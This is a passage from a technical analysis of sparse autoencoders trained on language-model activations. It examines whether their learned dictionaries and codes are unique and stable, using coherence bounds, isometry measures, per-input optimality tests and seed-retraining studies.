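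Their guarantee for the greedy algorithm has a smaller factor, at least √(2 ln m). That would put the error at about 0.38 in the small case and 0.33 in the large one, and both are informative. The theorem requires every nonzero coefficient to satisfy

|z_i| · (1 − (2k − 1)μ) ≥ 2σ√(2(1 + α) ln m).

The bracket on the left is positive only under the coherence condition for uniqueness, which both examples violate. If we ignore overlap between atoms by setting μ to zero, and also set α to zero, the theorem holds with a probability of at least 80 per cent. For equal coefficients, it then allows an FVU of up to 29 per cent in the small case and 74 per cent in the large one, compared with about 0.6 and 0.5 per cent under worst-case noise. So random residuals of the observed size would not by themselves hide the features, and overlap between atoms is the larger difficulty.

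The estimate for the one-step encoder agrees. Noise adds a variance of about σ² to every score, which in the small case is only about a sixth of the variance from interference. If the coefficients are equal, including the noise raises the number of wrong features from about four to about six of 40. But replacing even four of 40 equal features moves the code by 0.45 of its length, five times the oracle's error.

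Ben-Haim and colleagues' simulations also show this problem. As the noise decreased, the errors of the greedy and ℓ1 methods kept falling, but the error of thresholding levelled off, because interference from strong coefficients can hide weak ones however little noise there is.

### Are SAE residuals random?

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, tested how predictable the residuals are. They ran published SAEs on about 247,000 activation vectors from each of Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, leaving out the first 200 tokens of each text. They fitted linear functions of the activation vector to 150,000 examples and tested them on the rest. These functions explained 15 to 72 per cent of the variance in the residual vector and 70 to 95 per cent of the variance in its squared length.

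The first range is weaker evidence against random noise than it seems, because the activation vector contains the noise and a linear function of the vector can partly predict it. In directions where the features contribute almost nothing, the activation is nearly all noise and the prediction is nearly perfect. Engels and colleagues instead interpret the result as a sign that SAEs largely fail to learn some large linear subspaces, and both explanations could be true.

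The second range is much harder to reconcile with white noise. In 2,304 dimensions, the squared length of Gaussian white noise varies by only about 3 per cent from one token to the next. If the noise is independent of the features, no linear function of the activation can predict that variation. But real residuals are predictably larger on some tokens than on others. Engels and colleagues also found that wide SAEs have large errors on the same tokens as narrow ones.

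The oracle's error can remain small even when the residuals vary in length. If the noise on each token is equally strong in all directions, the fraction k/d applies to that token at any noise level. The noise does not have to be white, because a fixed vector has, on average, k/d of its squared length in the span of k random directions. This holds even if all the residuals lie in a small subspace. The estimate fails only if the residual is related to the atoms active on the same token.

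There are good reasons to expect such a relation. In Engels and colleagues' account, part of the residual consists of features the SAE has not yet learned. They cite earlier work showing that some features that appear only in wider SAEs are finer-grained versions of features in narrower ones. If a narrow SAE has an atom for a general concept but not for a special case of it, the missing part probably overlaps with the active general atom.

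An SAE's residual can't show how large this effect is. When the coefficients are fit by least squares, the code absorbs all the noise in the span of the active dictionary vectors, so the residual is orthogonal to that span. An SAE's encoder doesn't fit its coefficients perfectly, but the same problem applies.

The error in the code grows with the square root of the share of the residual's squared length that lies in the active span. In the small case, that share is 5 per cent for random noise, and the error is 0.09. If the share were 25 per cent, the error would be about 0.20. At 100 per cent it would be 0.41, or at most 0.53 after allowing for the overlap within a typical set of 40 random atoms. None of these figures is vacuous, so a moderate relation between the residual and the active atoms would weaken the estimate but leave it informative. All of the figures depend on the support being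 correct.

Engels and colleagues also examined the part of the SAE error that no linear function could predict. In middle layers, this nonlinear part stays roughly constant as the dictionary widens at a fixed sparsity, which is consistent with an error floor like the one Gao and colleagues found for GPT-4. New SAEs trained on each part of the error reconstructed the nonlinear part less well and learned less interpretable features from it. Replacing the encoder with a stepwise search for better codes reduced the nonlinear part only slightly. Using the outputs of SAEs from earlier layers reduced it more, so at least some of it depends on the model's earlier computation. Both the linear and nonlinear parts raise the language model's prediction loss in proportion to their size.

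### Random atoms and uniform supports

Of the remaining assumptions, Gaussian atoms are the least worrying. In their 2009 paper, Donoho and Tanner solved millions of linear programs with matrices from many different random families, and to the naked eye the transitions appeared in the same places. Using statistical tests, they did find differences at finite sizes, but these shrank as the problems grew. They left open exactly which matrices behave this way, and they did not test dictionaries trained by gradient descent, which contain near-duplicates and opposite pairs.

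Averaging over supports makes isolated bad pairs less important. If 100 of the 16,384 atoms in a Gemma Scope SAE have a near-duplicate, a uniformly random support of 50 atoms includes at least one of those 100 atoms 26 per cent of the time. If only ten atoms have a near-duplicate, this happens 3 per cent of the time.

But real supports are far from uniform. If every atom in the small case were equally common, each would be active on about 1 per cent of tokens. Sun and colleagues found dense atoms that are active on more than 30 per cent, and most of those have a nearly opposite partner. Because this unusual geometry is concentrated in frequently active atoms, an average over uniform supports would understate its effect.

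Unequal frequencies would do no harm if the atoms were random. In a random dictionary, no support is special, so ℓ1 minimisation is equally likely to succeed on any fixed one. *Phase Transitions with Structured Sparsity* (2024) reports that when supports have built-in structure, the threshold for most supports stays the same, while the threshold for all supports changes with the number of supports the structure permits. The theory requires the supports to be independent of the geometry of the atoms.

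Training is likely to break that independence, because related features often occur together and may also point in similar directions. Vompa gives the example of "Christmas" and "December", whose overlap helps a decoder when both are present but could cause errors on "Christmas in July". The interference then no longer averages out. Suppose 20 of the 40 active features belong to one topic, and an inactive feature on the same topic has a cosine of 0.05 with each of them, which would not look suspicious for any single pair. If all the coefficients equal 1, the inactive feature scores 20 × 0.05 = 1, as high as an active feature on another topic. By comparison, random interference in the small case has a standard deviation of only 0.23.

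Hierarchies cause a different problem. If "poodle" is never active without "dog", a dictionary can replace the poodle atom with one along the sum of the two directions. Whenever a poodle appears with both coefficients equal, the code then needs one atom instead of two. The new code reconstructs the data exactly and is sparser than the true one, so a method that minimizes the number of active atoms will select it. The phase-transition results don't rule this out, because they take the dictionary as given. If the two original directions are orthogonal, the new atom has a cosine of 0.71 with "dog", and the learned dictionary is more coherent than the true features.

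## Can a trained dictionary be certified on the data it actually sees?

Average-case results assume that supports are unrelated to the geometry of the atoms, which is probably false for a trained SAE. One can instead run the SAE, record which atoms are active together, and test only those sets. This also leaves far fewer sets to test. The small case has about 10¹⁷⁰ sets of 80 atoms, but its 512 million training tokens form only about 10¹⁷ pairs, and each pair gives one set to test, the union of the two tokens' supports.

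### Isometry on the active atoms

Nelson and colleagues use this idea in their theorem about matching two SAEs. Its isometry condition, which they call the approximate restricted isometry property (aRIP), covers only unions of two supports that occur in the data and requires a distortion δ below one on each union.

To measure the distortion on a set S of atoms, one starts with the Gram matrix, the table of all cosines between atoms in the set. Its eigenvalues λ are the factors by which the dictionary multiplies squared length along |S| perpendicular directions in the space of codes. They average exactly 1, and the distortion is the largest deviation from 1. Nelson and colleagues report the mean squared deviation instead:

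R = (1/|S|) · Σ (λᵢ − 1)².

R also equals |S| − 1 times the mean squared cosine between different atoms in the set, so it can be computed without eigenvalues. During training, multiplying the Gram matrix by one random vector gives a good enough estimate, so using R as a penalty takes little compute.

For S, they take the 2k atoms with the largest encoder scores on a single input, before the SAE discards all but k. They reason that the discarded atoms tend to point in similar directions to the active ones, so these sets should be among the most troublesome. The choice should catch many near-duplicates, because two atoms with almost the same encoder vector get almost the same score. However, the k discarded atoms may not be the support of any input, so the measured sets are not quite the ones in the definition.

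For random atoms, R should be about 79/768 ≈ 0.103 in the small case. SAEs that Nelson and colleagues trained on synthetic data from random directions had an R between 0.098 and 0.106. On Pythia-160M, the standard TopK SAE and a version that allows negative coefficients both had an R of 0.183. Adding the penalty to the second version reduced R to 0.114. This removed about 86 per cent of the excess over random atoms, while the reconstruction error rose only from 0.177 to 0.179.

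If the data use all atoms equally, little further improvement is possible. By the Welch argument, R averages at least 0.084 over random sets of 80 atoms for any dictionary. It can fall below that only if atoms that are active together overlap less than other atoms do.

A score close to that of random atoms is evidence of good geometry, but it doesn't show that the atoms mean anything. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that SAEs with some components frozen at random values match fully trained ones on standard evaluation metrics for real language-model activations. R also doesn't track stability closely in the synthetic experiments. With random true atoms, the standard TopK SAE had the lowest R (0.098) but the worst agreement between training runs. With clustered true atoms, the SAE with the highest R (0.230) had the best agreement.

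### What the average hides

An R of 0.183 means that the 80 eigenvalues have a root-mean-square deviation of √0.183 ≈ 0.43 from 1. Although this average is well below 1, the theorem's δ is the largest deviation, which could be as high as √(79 × 0.183) ≈ 3.8 for the same R.

The average also does not rule out eigenvalues of zero. If any eigenvalue is zero, the atoms are linearly dependent and codes on that set are not unique. When r of the 80 eigenvalues are zero and the others are equal, R is r/(80 − r), so the measured value of 0.183 is compatible with 12 zero eigenvalues. Ruling out even one would require R below 1/79 ≈ 0.013, about a fourteenth of the measured value.

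| Dictionary on Pythia-160M | R | Root-mean-square deviation | Largest deviation allowed | Zero eigenvalues allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random atoms (expected) | 0.103 | 0.32 | 2.9 | 7 |
| TopK | 0.183 | 0.43 | 3.8 | 12 |
| Signed coefficients and penalty | 0.114 | 0.34 | 3.0 | 8 |
| Same, with multistep encoder | 0.132 | 0.36 | 3.2 | 9 |

Random atoms almost certainly have no zero eigenvalues, so R cannot distinguish a well-behaved set from a degenerate one. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that their measure captures the average deviation, while the condition concerns the largest one.

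R is also averaged over inputs, so a rare pair of nearly parallel atoms barely changes it. A pair with a cosine of 0.97 pushes the smallest eigenvalue of any set that contains it down to 0.03 or less, but adds only 2 × 0.97²/80 ≈ 0.024 to that set's R. If both atoms were active together on one input in a hundred, the reported average would rise by about 0.0002.

aRIP is much stricter about such pairs than the measurement is. It covers the union of two supports from independent inputs, and any two live atoms appear together in some such union, even if they are never active on the same token. Restricting the condition to the data therefore excludes most large sets of atoms but no pairs of live atoms. If two live atoms have a cosine of 0.97, δ is at least 0.97, and for k = 40 the theorem would then permit a relative error of at most 0.00005, even with the most favourable diversity constant.

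Suppose instead that the TopK dictionary has no such pairs and that its eigenvalues are spread out like those of a random set. They would range from (1 − √R)² to (1 + √R)², or from 0.33 to 2.04. The upper end would make δ at least 1.04, which is still above one. This failure is less serious than a zero eigenvalue, because the proof uses the upper limit only to bound the angle between two spans, and a version with separate upper and lower limits would still work. The lower end gives a σ_min of about 0.57. With the observed reconstruction error, the bound on the difference between two codes is 2 × 0.407/0.57 ≈ 1.42, slightly more than the difference between two non-negative codes of equal length that share no active entries. The bound is 1.28 for the penalised dictionary and 1.21 with the multistep encoder.

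The penalty makes the dictionary nearly as good as a random one, but even a random one is not good enough at this level of error.

### Measuring the smallest eigenvalue

Reporting the smallest eigenvalue for each input would fix several of these problems with little computation. In the small case, building an 80-by-80 Gram matrix takes about 2.5 million multiplications and finding its eigenvalues takes perhaps another million or two, compared with the 3.1 million already needed to run the encoder on one token.

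The square root of the smallest eigenvalue is σ_min for that set of atoms. Any two codes that use only those atoms and reconstruct the input to within ε therefore differ by at most 2ε/σ_min. Each input would get its own bound, calculated from its residual. A developer could then report, for example, the share of tokens with a bound below 1, which would be more informative than one number for the whole dictionary.

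Sampling would also limit how often the condition could fail. If 300,000 random pairs of inputs included no union of supports with a smallest eigenvalue below 0.2, we could be 95 per cent confident that fewer than one pair in 100,000 violates that limit. This does not conflict with the hardness results, because the estimate does not rule out violations in rare sets that the sample missed. It would not satisfy the theorem, which requires the condition to hold for every pair of supports that can occur, but most uses of an SAE can tolerate a small share of bad tokens.

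Random pairs of inputs would mostly test unrelated supports. The top-2k sets complement them by testing atoms that compete on the same token. Neither sample covers another code that uses atoms outside the chosen set, so a good result would not prove that a code is unique.

### A dictionary designed to be unique

Another approach is to restrict the dictionary in advance so that a uniqueness theorem can apply. In *Expander Sparse Autoencoders*, Mendoza-Smith (2026) uses a random mask, fixed before training, to limit each atom to at most c nonzero coordinates out of d. The main practical benefit is reduced storage. With 4,096 atoms in 512 dimensions, the size of the main experiments on Pythia-70M, setting c to 7 reduces the number of learned decoder values by a factor of 73.

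The mask helps with uniqueness because sparse atoms can interfere only where they share coordinates. Let ω be the largest share of overlap in any set of up to 2k atoms, so that s atoms always touch at least (1 − ω)cs different coordinates. (A mask with small ω is an expander, hence the name.) Let β be √c times the largest absolute entry of any atom. It is 1 if all nonzero entries have the same magnitude and grows as atoms concentrate on fewer coordinates. Mendoza-Smith proves that every vector v with at most 2k nonzero entries satisfies

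‖Dv‖₁ ≥ √c · (1/β − 2βω) · ‖v‖₁,

where ‖·‖₁ is the sum of absolute values. The proof assigns each coordinate to the atom with the largest coefficient among those that touch it. The other atoms there can at worst cancel that contribution, and ω and β limit how much they can cancel in total.

If 2β²ω is below 1, the right-hand side is positive for every nonzero v. Any 2k atoms are then linearly independent, so every k-sparse code is unique. Another corollary bounds the difference between two k-sparse codes by the difference between their reconstructions, both measured by the sum of absolute values. Under a stricter condition, β²ω(2k + 1) < 1, a greedy algorithm finds the correct support.

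This theorem can certify only values of k below d/c. Since β is at least 1, ω must be below one half, so 2k atoms must touch more than kc coordinates, and there are only d coordinates.

| Nonzero coordinates per atom (c) | Largest k that counting allows | Relative error at k = 64 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 73 | 0.541 |
| 50 | 10 | 0.489 |
| 200 | 2 | 0.415 |
| 512 (standard SAE) | none | 0.342 |

Mendoza-Smith tested k = 16, 32, 64 and 128, so counting rules out every setting except c = 7 with k up to 64. Those settings also fail. Mendoza-Smith searched for sets of atoms with high overlap, combined the result with the measured β, and found 2β²ω well above 1 for every trained model. At k = 64, even a typical set breaks the condition. By my calculation, 128 atoms with random masks and c = 7 typically have an overlap of about 0.53, which is above one half.

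The condition is demanding even at k = 1. Among 8.4 million pairs of random seven-coordinate masks, a few share four coordinates, so ω is at least 4/14. The theorem then certifies k = 1 only if no entry of any atom exceeds 0.5 in absolute value. If an atom's seven entries were equal in magnitude, each would be 0.38, so all 4,096 atoms would need entries of nearly equal magnitude, which nothing in the training encourages.

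Mendoza-Smith presents the theorem as motivation for the design and does not claim that it covers the trained models. The theorem does apply to large enough problems, where k can grow in proportion to d if the atoms stay flat.

The stability corollary would be vacuous at these errors even if its conditions held. In the best case, with flat atoms and no overlap, its bound on the relative difference between two codes is at least 2ε√(d/(ck)), assuming the code and the input have equal norm. Without overlap, 2k atoms need 2kc coordinates, so d/(ck) is at least 2 and the bound is at least 2.8ε. The bound can be below 1, and so useful, only if ε is below 0.35. The standard SAE barely meets that requirement, and none of the expander SAEs does.

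The design also increases reconstruction error. At c = 7, the squared error is roughly 2.5 times that of the standard SAE. Part of the increase comes from using the transposed dictionary as the encoder, since an SAE with that restriction but no mask has a relative error of 0.388. The proportional increase was about the same on Qwen2.5-3B, where the error at layer 12 rose from 0.489 to 0.764. Lowering c raises the certifiable k but also the error, which weakens any stability bound.

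### Penalising overlap between atoms

Miller and colleagues keep dense atoms and add the sum of the squared cosines between them to the training loss. They start from a TopK SAE with 65,536 atoms and k = 20 for Gemma 2 2B, and fine-tune it on mathematical word problems with penalty weights from 0 to 10⁻⁴. To save computation, each training step applies the penalty to 1,024 randomly chosen atoms. They then freeze the decoder and fine-tune the language model to work with it in place.

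The measured penalty fell steadily as its weight increased, and accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, did not drop. Edits to single features also worked better. When Miller and colleagues replaced the feature for one first name with the feature for another, the new name appeared in the output about 75 per cent of the time at the highest weight, up from 62 per cent without the penalty.

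None of this certifies k = 20. The coherence condition would require every pair of atoms to have an absolute cosine below 1/39, or 0.0256. A dictionary of this size cannot have a coherence below 0.0205, so meeting the condition is possible in principle, but only if the atoms are arranged almost perfectly.

The sum of squared cosines that Miller and colleagues penalise only weakly constrains the largest cosine. For random atoms in 2,304 dimensions, the mean squared cosine is 0.000434, and the lowest possible value for 65,536 atoms is 0.000419. Random atoms are already within 4 per cent of the optimum, yet their largest cosine is about 0.13, which certifies only k = 4. Even minimising the penalty over the whole dictionary would not guarantee a higher k.

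The penalty also does little to separate individual near-duplicates. Both atoms of a pair appear in the sample of 1,024 only about once every 4,096 steps. At the highest weight, a pair with a cosine of 0.97 therefore adds about 2 × 10⁻⁸ to the average loss, so keeping both atoms lowers the total loss if it improves reconstruction by more than that. A penalty aimed at certification would have to find and act on each atom's nearest neighbours, or target atoms that are active together, as Nelson and colleagues do.

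Miller and colleagues retrain the language model around the SAE, so a guarantee for their dictionary would apply to the modified model. That may be acceptable to someone who wants an easily edited model, but it would not show that the original model's features were unique.

### Testing one code at a time

A certificate can also apply to a single input after the SAE has encoded it. *A Simple Test to Check the Optimality of Sparse Signal Approximations* (Gribonval, Figueras i Ventura and Vandergheynst, 2005) gives a condition under which any other code that is at least as sparse and reconstructs the input at least as well must use the same atoms. The test works for codes from any algorithm and assumes nothing about a true code.

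The test starts with the inner products between the residual e and all the atoms. Let A₁ be the largest of them in absolute value, and let A₂ₖ be the square root of the sum of the squares of the 2k largest. The SAE's support passes if

A₁ + A₂ₖ < ½ · σ²_min · z_min,

where z_min is the smallest nonzero coefficient and σ_min covers all sets of 2k atoms.

Let v be the difference between a rival code and the SAE's code, so that the rival's residual is e − Dv. If the norm of this residual is at most that of e, then ‖Dv‖² is at most twice the inner product of e and Dv. ‖Dv‖² is also at least σ²_min‖v‖², and the inner product depends on e only through its inner products with the atoms where v is nonzero. So every entry of v has magnitude at most (A₁ + A₂ₖ)/σ²_min. If this bound is less than z_min, the rival code uses every atom that the SAE's code uses, and it cannot add another because it may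 not use more atoms than the SAE. The argument does not need the factor of ½, so the published test is stricter than necessary.

Unlike the worst-case bounds, the test accounts for the residual's direction. A large residual doesn't cause failure if no atoms point along it, so SAE codes might pass.

The next table shows both cases under favourable assumptions. The input has length one, all k coefficients are equal, the atoms are random, and the residual is white noise orthogonal to the active atoms. The inner products are then approximately normal with standard deviation ε/√d, which gives A₁ and A₂ₖ.

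| | Small case | Large case |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the inner products | 0.0147 | 0.0090 |
| A₁ | 0.054 | 0.044 |
| A₂ₖ | 0.35 | 0.37 |
| A₁ + A₂ₖ | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Each coefficient (z_min) | 0.144 | 0.116 |
| Limit if σ_min = 1 | 0.072 | 0.058 |
| Limit with σ_min of a typical random set | 0.033 | 0.041 |

Both codes fail, by a factor of about six or seven if σ_min is 1 and by 10 to 12 with a typical σ_min. Dropping the unnecessary ½ halves these factors, but both codes still fail. No single atom fits the noise well enough to replace an active one, since 0.054 is well below 0.144. The failure comes from A₂ₖ, because a rival code can use the 80 atoms out of 4,096 that best fit the noise, or the best 100 out of a million. If σ_min is 1, the small case would pass at an FVU of about 0.6 per cent and the large case at about 1 per cent.

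Unequal coefficients make the test much harder to pass. If the coefficients follow the positive half of a normal distribution, the smallest of 40 is typically about 3 per cent of their root mean square, and the small case fails by a factor of about 180.

A weaker conclusion still holds in principle. Any atom whose coefficient is larger than (A₁ + A₂ₖ)/σ²_min must stay active in every rival code, though the other atoms may change. With σ_min at 1, this threshold is 41 per cent of the input's length in the small case. With a typical σ_min it is 89 per cent, so only an atom that accounts for nearly the whole reconstruction would exceed it.

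The inner products are easy to compute for a real SAE, but σ_min over all sets of 2k atoms is not. Gribonval and colleagues suggest a lower bound based on cumulative coherence, σ²_min ≥ 1 − μ₁(2k − 1), but using it reintroduces the coherence condition and its limits on k. In their example, a union of orthonormal bases that overlap as little as possible, the bound guarantees σ²_min ≥ 2/3 only up to k = 5 in 768 dimensions.

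For actual SAEs, the test's weakness does not fully explain the failure. Mendoza-Smith kept trained dictionaries fixed and replaced the encoder with orthogonal matching pursuit, a greedy algorithm that adds one atom at a time and refits all the coefficients after each step. On Pythia-70M with k = 64, this reduced the standard SAE's relative error from 0.343 to 0.270. So other codes exist that are just as sparse and reconstruct better, although they may use negative coefficients, which the SAE's codes do not.

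Most of the improvement seems to come from choosing different atoms. For the expander SAE with c = 7, the encoder's error was 0.570. Refitting the coefficients of the 64 highest-scoring atoms reduced it to 0.546. Choosing the atoms one at a time instead reduced it to 0.458, so about four-fifths of the gain came from the choice of atoms. The test correctly rejects the encoder's codes, since a better support is available.

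### Bounds on recovering the true code

*Diagnosing and Fixing Latent Recovery in Sparse Autoencoders* (Fumero, 2026), a talk at an ICLR 2026 workshop, considers how an encoder can return the wrong code even when the dictionary is correct and the reconstruction is exact. It derives an upper bound on the resulting error that depends on the dictionary's coherence and the sparsity, and a lower bound that depends on how unstable the encoder and decoder are when applied in turn. It also proposes a training penalty that encourages self-consistent codes. The penalty improved recovery on synthetic and real data.

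The abstract gives no numerical values for either bound. If the upper bound uses the largest cosine, it will have the same problem with near-duplicates as the classical coherence results.

The lower bound suggests a test that developers can run without knowing the true features. They can take a code z from the SAE, compute Dz, and encode that vector again. Dz has an exact k-sparse code by construction, so noise and missing features cannot explain any difference between z and the new code. A large difference would mean either that the encoder failed to find an existing code or that Dz has more than one. Developers could distinguish these cases by computing the smallest singular value of the matrix formed by the atoms used in either code. If it is well above zero, the two codes cannot both reconstruct Dz exactly, so the encoder has failed to recover z.

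## How stable are trained SAEs, and do the bounds predict it?

Several groups have retrained SAEs with different random seeds and measured how well the results agree.

### Retraining with a new seed

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained TopK SAEs with 32,768 atoms on the sixth feedforward layer of Pythia-160M. Every run saw the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. To compare two runs, they paired the encoder vectors and the decoder atoms separately, using the Hungarian algorithm to find the one-to-one pairing with the highest average cosine. They counted a feature as shared only if both pairings gave it the same partner and both cosines were at least 0.7. Only 42 per cent of features were shared. For an SAE with 131,072 atoms on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30 per cent.

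Even with nine Pythia SAEs, about 35 per cent of the features in any one SAE had no match in the other eight. Some of these unmatched features were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its nearest counterpart in another run was unrelated.

Song and colleagues reached a more optimistic conclusion. They trained SAEs with 16,384 atoms on layer 8 of Pythia-160M, three times per setting, and measured the mean absolute cosine between paired atoms. TopK SAEs scored about 0.80. But they tried several settings for each type of SAE and kept the one with the highest agreement, so this score is near the top of what this design achieves.

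Nelson and colleagues, whose study provided the small case, found a mean cosine of 0.813 between the paired atoms of TopK SAEs. They also used the pairing to compare the codes that two SAEs gave the same token. The number of atoms active in both codes was 0.398 times the number active in at least one. With 40 active atoms in each code, about 23 are shared and 17 in each are not. The distance between the codes was 0.492 times their mean length.

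*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* reports the largest experiment, with 96 runs of TopK SAEs (16,384 atoms, k = 64) on layer 7 of GPT-2. It measured how often each atom reappeared in the other runs with a cosine of at least 0.7. On average, an atom reappeared in about 75 per cent of them. About 52 per cent of atoms were stable, reappearing in at least 95 per cent of runs, and 10 per cent were unstable, reappearing in at most 5 per cent. The stable group nearly vanished in SAEs trained on a GPT-2 with random weights, so the agreement depends on something the language model has learned.

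### What counts as a match

These results differ partly because the studies measure stability differently. A mean cosine of 0.80 includes the partial similarity of poor matches, whereas a threshold counts them as failures. Paulo and Belrose also require the encoder vectors to match, which the GPT-2 study does not.

Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, show how much measured stability depends on the criterion. They compared SAEs trained on 5 to 50 million tokens of Gemma 2 2B activations with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. For BatchTopK SAEs at 5 million tokens, 67 per cent of features had the same partner under the encoder and decoder pairings. The mean cosine between paired atoms was 0.45, and only 2 per cent of features passed the test that Paulo and Belrose use. At 50 million tokens, 83 per cent had the same partner under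 both pairings and 29 per cent passed the test. Reconstruction was already close to the reference by then, so it becomes good well before the features become reproducible.

(Two of the three example pairs in that paper have the same index in both SAEs. This would be a remarkable coincidence unless the runs shared an initialisation, so agreement between different seeds may be lower.)

The choice of pairing algorithm matters much less. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* pairs each atom with its nearest neighbour and allows several atoms to share one. Switching to the Hungarian algorithm left the set of matched features about 98 per cent the same. Paulo and Belrose also found little difference.

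The threshold of 0.7 is lenient, since it accepts atoms up to about 45 degrees apart, but a match that close is very unlikely to occur by chance in a large space. With 4,096 random atoms in 768 dimensions, the best match for a given direction typically has an absolute cosine of about 0.13. Chance matters more in small synthetic problems. In Song and colleagues' test with 16 atoms in 8 dimensions, standard SAEs scored 0.63, while the closest of 16 random directions typically has an absolute cosine of about 0.68, so those SAEs had learned little or nothing about the true atoms.

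### Frequency and width

Features that activate more often are more reproducible. In Song and colleagues' TopK SAEs, the mean cosine rose from 0.51 for atoms active on fewer than about 2.4 tokens per million to 0.96 for those active on more than 26,700 per million. In the GPT-2 study, unstable atoms were active on 0.18 per cent of tokens on average, compared with 0.44 per cent for stable ones. Unstable atoms also mattered less to reconstruction. Removing them reduced explained variance only slightly, even when the team removed four times as many unstable atoms as stable ones to compensate for their lower frequency.

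The pattern has exceptions. Paulo and Belrose found a significant number of unmatched features that were active more often than the average feature shared by all their runs.

They also found that wider SAEs share a smaller fraction of their features. The GPT-2 study's results are mixed. Increasing the width from 16,384 to 65,536 atoms reduced the unstable fraction from 22 to 9 per cent at layer 4 of GPT-2 but raised it from 6 to 47 per cent at layer 7 of Pythia-160M. However, the number of stable atoms, calculated by multiplying the stable fraction by the width, rose in all nine combinations of model and layer, by factors of 2.5 to 6.0. At layer 7 of GPT-2, for example, it rose from about 7,300 to 28,300. So a wider SAE can find many more reproducible features even if they make up a smaller percentage of its total.

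### Measured codes against the bounds

In the small case, the stability bound was 1.20 for two codes over the same dictionary and a typical set of atoms. Two runs have different dictionaries, which adds another term. A mean cosine of 0.813 between paired atoms gives a root-mean-square distance of √(2 × 0.187) ≈ 0.61. If the differences between paired atoms point in unrelated directions, they add about 0.61 times the code's norm, and the bound becomes (2 × 0.407 + 0.61)/0.677 ≈ 2.1. The next table repeats this calculation for the other SAEs that Nelson and colleagues trained on Pythia-160M.

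| SAE on Pythia-160M | Mean cosine of paired atoms | Active atoms in common, of 40 | Code difference | Typical-set bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.813 | 23 | 0.49 | 2.1 |
| Signed coefficients | 0.873 | 31 | 0.21 | 2.0 |
| Signed, with overlap penalty | 0.858 | 28 | 0.26 | 2.0 |
| Same, with multistep encoder | 0.797 | 22 | 0.30 | 2.1 |

The bounds rule out nothing, because two codes of equal length can never differ by more than twice that length. But the measured differences are four to nine times smaller than the bounds, and well below the error of 1 from guessing zero. So a vacuous bound is not evidence that codes are unstable. The measurements are averages, and the codes for individual tokens may differ much more. On DINOv2, a vision model, the four designs had code differences between 0.37 and 0.45.

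The measurements also do not show the uniqueness that the classical theorems guarantee. A mean cosine of 0.80 means that at least one condition of Song and colleagues' uniqueness argument fails in practice, and the exact reconstruction condition certainly does.

Most of the disagreement involves small coefficients. If 17 of 40 equal coefficients belonged to different atoms, the two TopK codes would be about 0.93 apart. The measured distance is 0.49, so the atoms not in common hold at most about 12 per cent of each code's squared length (0.49² ≈ 0.24, split between two codes). For the signed SAE, the same calculation gives about 2 per cent. Two runs thus tend to agree on a token's strongest features, but their full lists of active features are quite different.

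A bound might be too large and still rank SAEs correctly. The GPT-2 results allow a rough test, because they cover several types of SAE at the same width. The table compares each SAE's atom stability with 2ε/σ_min, the typical-set bound for two codes over one dictionary. For the ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs, k is an average.

| SAE on GPT-2, layer 7 | k | Explained variance | Bound | Unstable atoms | Stable atoms |
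|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 1.04 | 5.3% | 62% |
| TopK | 48 | 0.882 | 1.06 | 8.0% | 56% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 1.11 | 9.8% | 52% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 1.15 | 11.8% | 50% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 1.11 | 3.4% | 62% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 1.23 | 3.8% | 60% |
| ReLU with ℓ1 penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 1.37 | 0.3% | 81% |

Among the TopK SAEs, the bound correctly predicts the direction of the change, since the bound and the stability of the atoms both get worse as k rises. Paulo and Belrose also found that overlap falls as k rises. Across types of SAE, the bound predicts stability badly, since the ReLU SAE has the worst bound but by far the most stable atoms.

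The bound can't account for how training chooses between solutions. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* suggests that regularisation leaves fewer nearly equivalent solutions. For instance, an ℓ1 penalty can favour one of two codes that reconstruct equally well, while TopK does not distinguish between them. Paulo and Belrose agree that ReLU SAEs are more stable than TopK SAEs, but Song and colleagues find them less stable. One likely reason is that the latter's standard SAE had many rarely active atoms, which lower an average over the whole dictionary.

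### Synthetic data with a known answer

Nobody knows whether a unique dictionary exists for real activations, but researchers can generate synthetic data that has one and see what prevents SAEs from finding it.

The noiseless synthetic data of Nelson and colleagues match the small case in dimension, width and sparsity, so the coherence limit for their random atoms is k = 3. The table's greedy search column shows the agreement when orthogonal matching pursuit replaces the SAE's encoder and the dictionary is unchanged.

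| SAE on synthetic data | Mean cosine of paired atoms | In common, of 40 (encoder) | In common, of 40 (greedy search) | Code difference (encoder) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.606 | 8 | 12 | 0.88 |
| Signed coefficients | 0.935 | 26 | 38 | 0.56 |
| Signed, penalty, multistep encoder | 0.999 | 40 | 40 | 0.02 |

The final design recovered essentially the same dictionary and codes in every run, even though it was far beyond the coherence limit and did not meet the conditions of the theorems about learned dictionaries. Training used about 82 million samples, whereas Garfinkle and Hillar's theorem requires about 10¹⁰¹. The relative error was about 0.03, above that theorem's limit of 0.019 for random atoms. With an error this small, the inequality for two runs finally gives a useful bound of about 0.16, which is eight times the measured difference.

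Allowing signed coefficients improved the dictionary most. Half of the true coefficients are negative, so a standard TopK SAE would need two opposite atoms for each feature, or 8,192 in all, but it had only 4,096. With signed coefficients, the dictionaries nearly matched, but the encoders still differed on 14 of 40 atoms. Greedy search over the same dictionaries reduced this to two, so the one-step encoder was now the main source of the differences. Training with a better encoder removed the remaining differences and also improved the dictionary.

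Barin-Pacela and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They replaced the encoder of trained SAEs with FISTA, an iterative method that solves for each code separately, but this did not close the gap between the recovered codes and the true ones. With the true dictionary, FISTA recovered the codes almost perfectly at every scale they tested. They conclude that the learned dictionary is the bottleneck, because its atoms point in substantially wrong directions.

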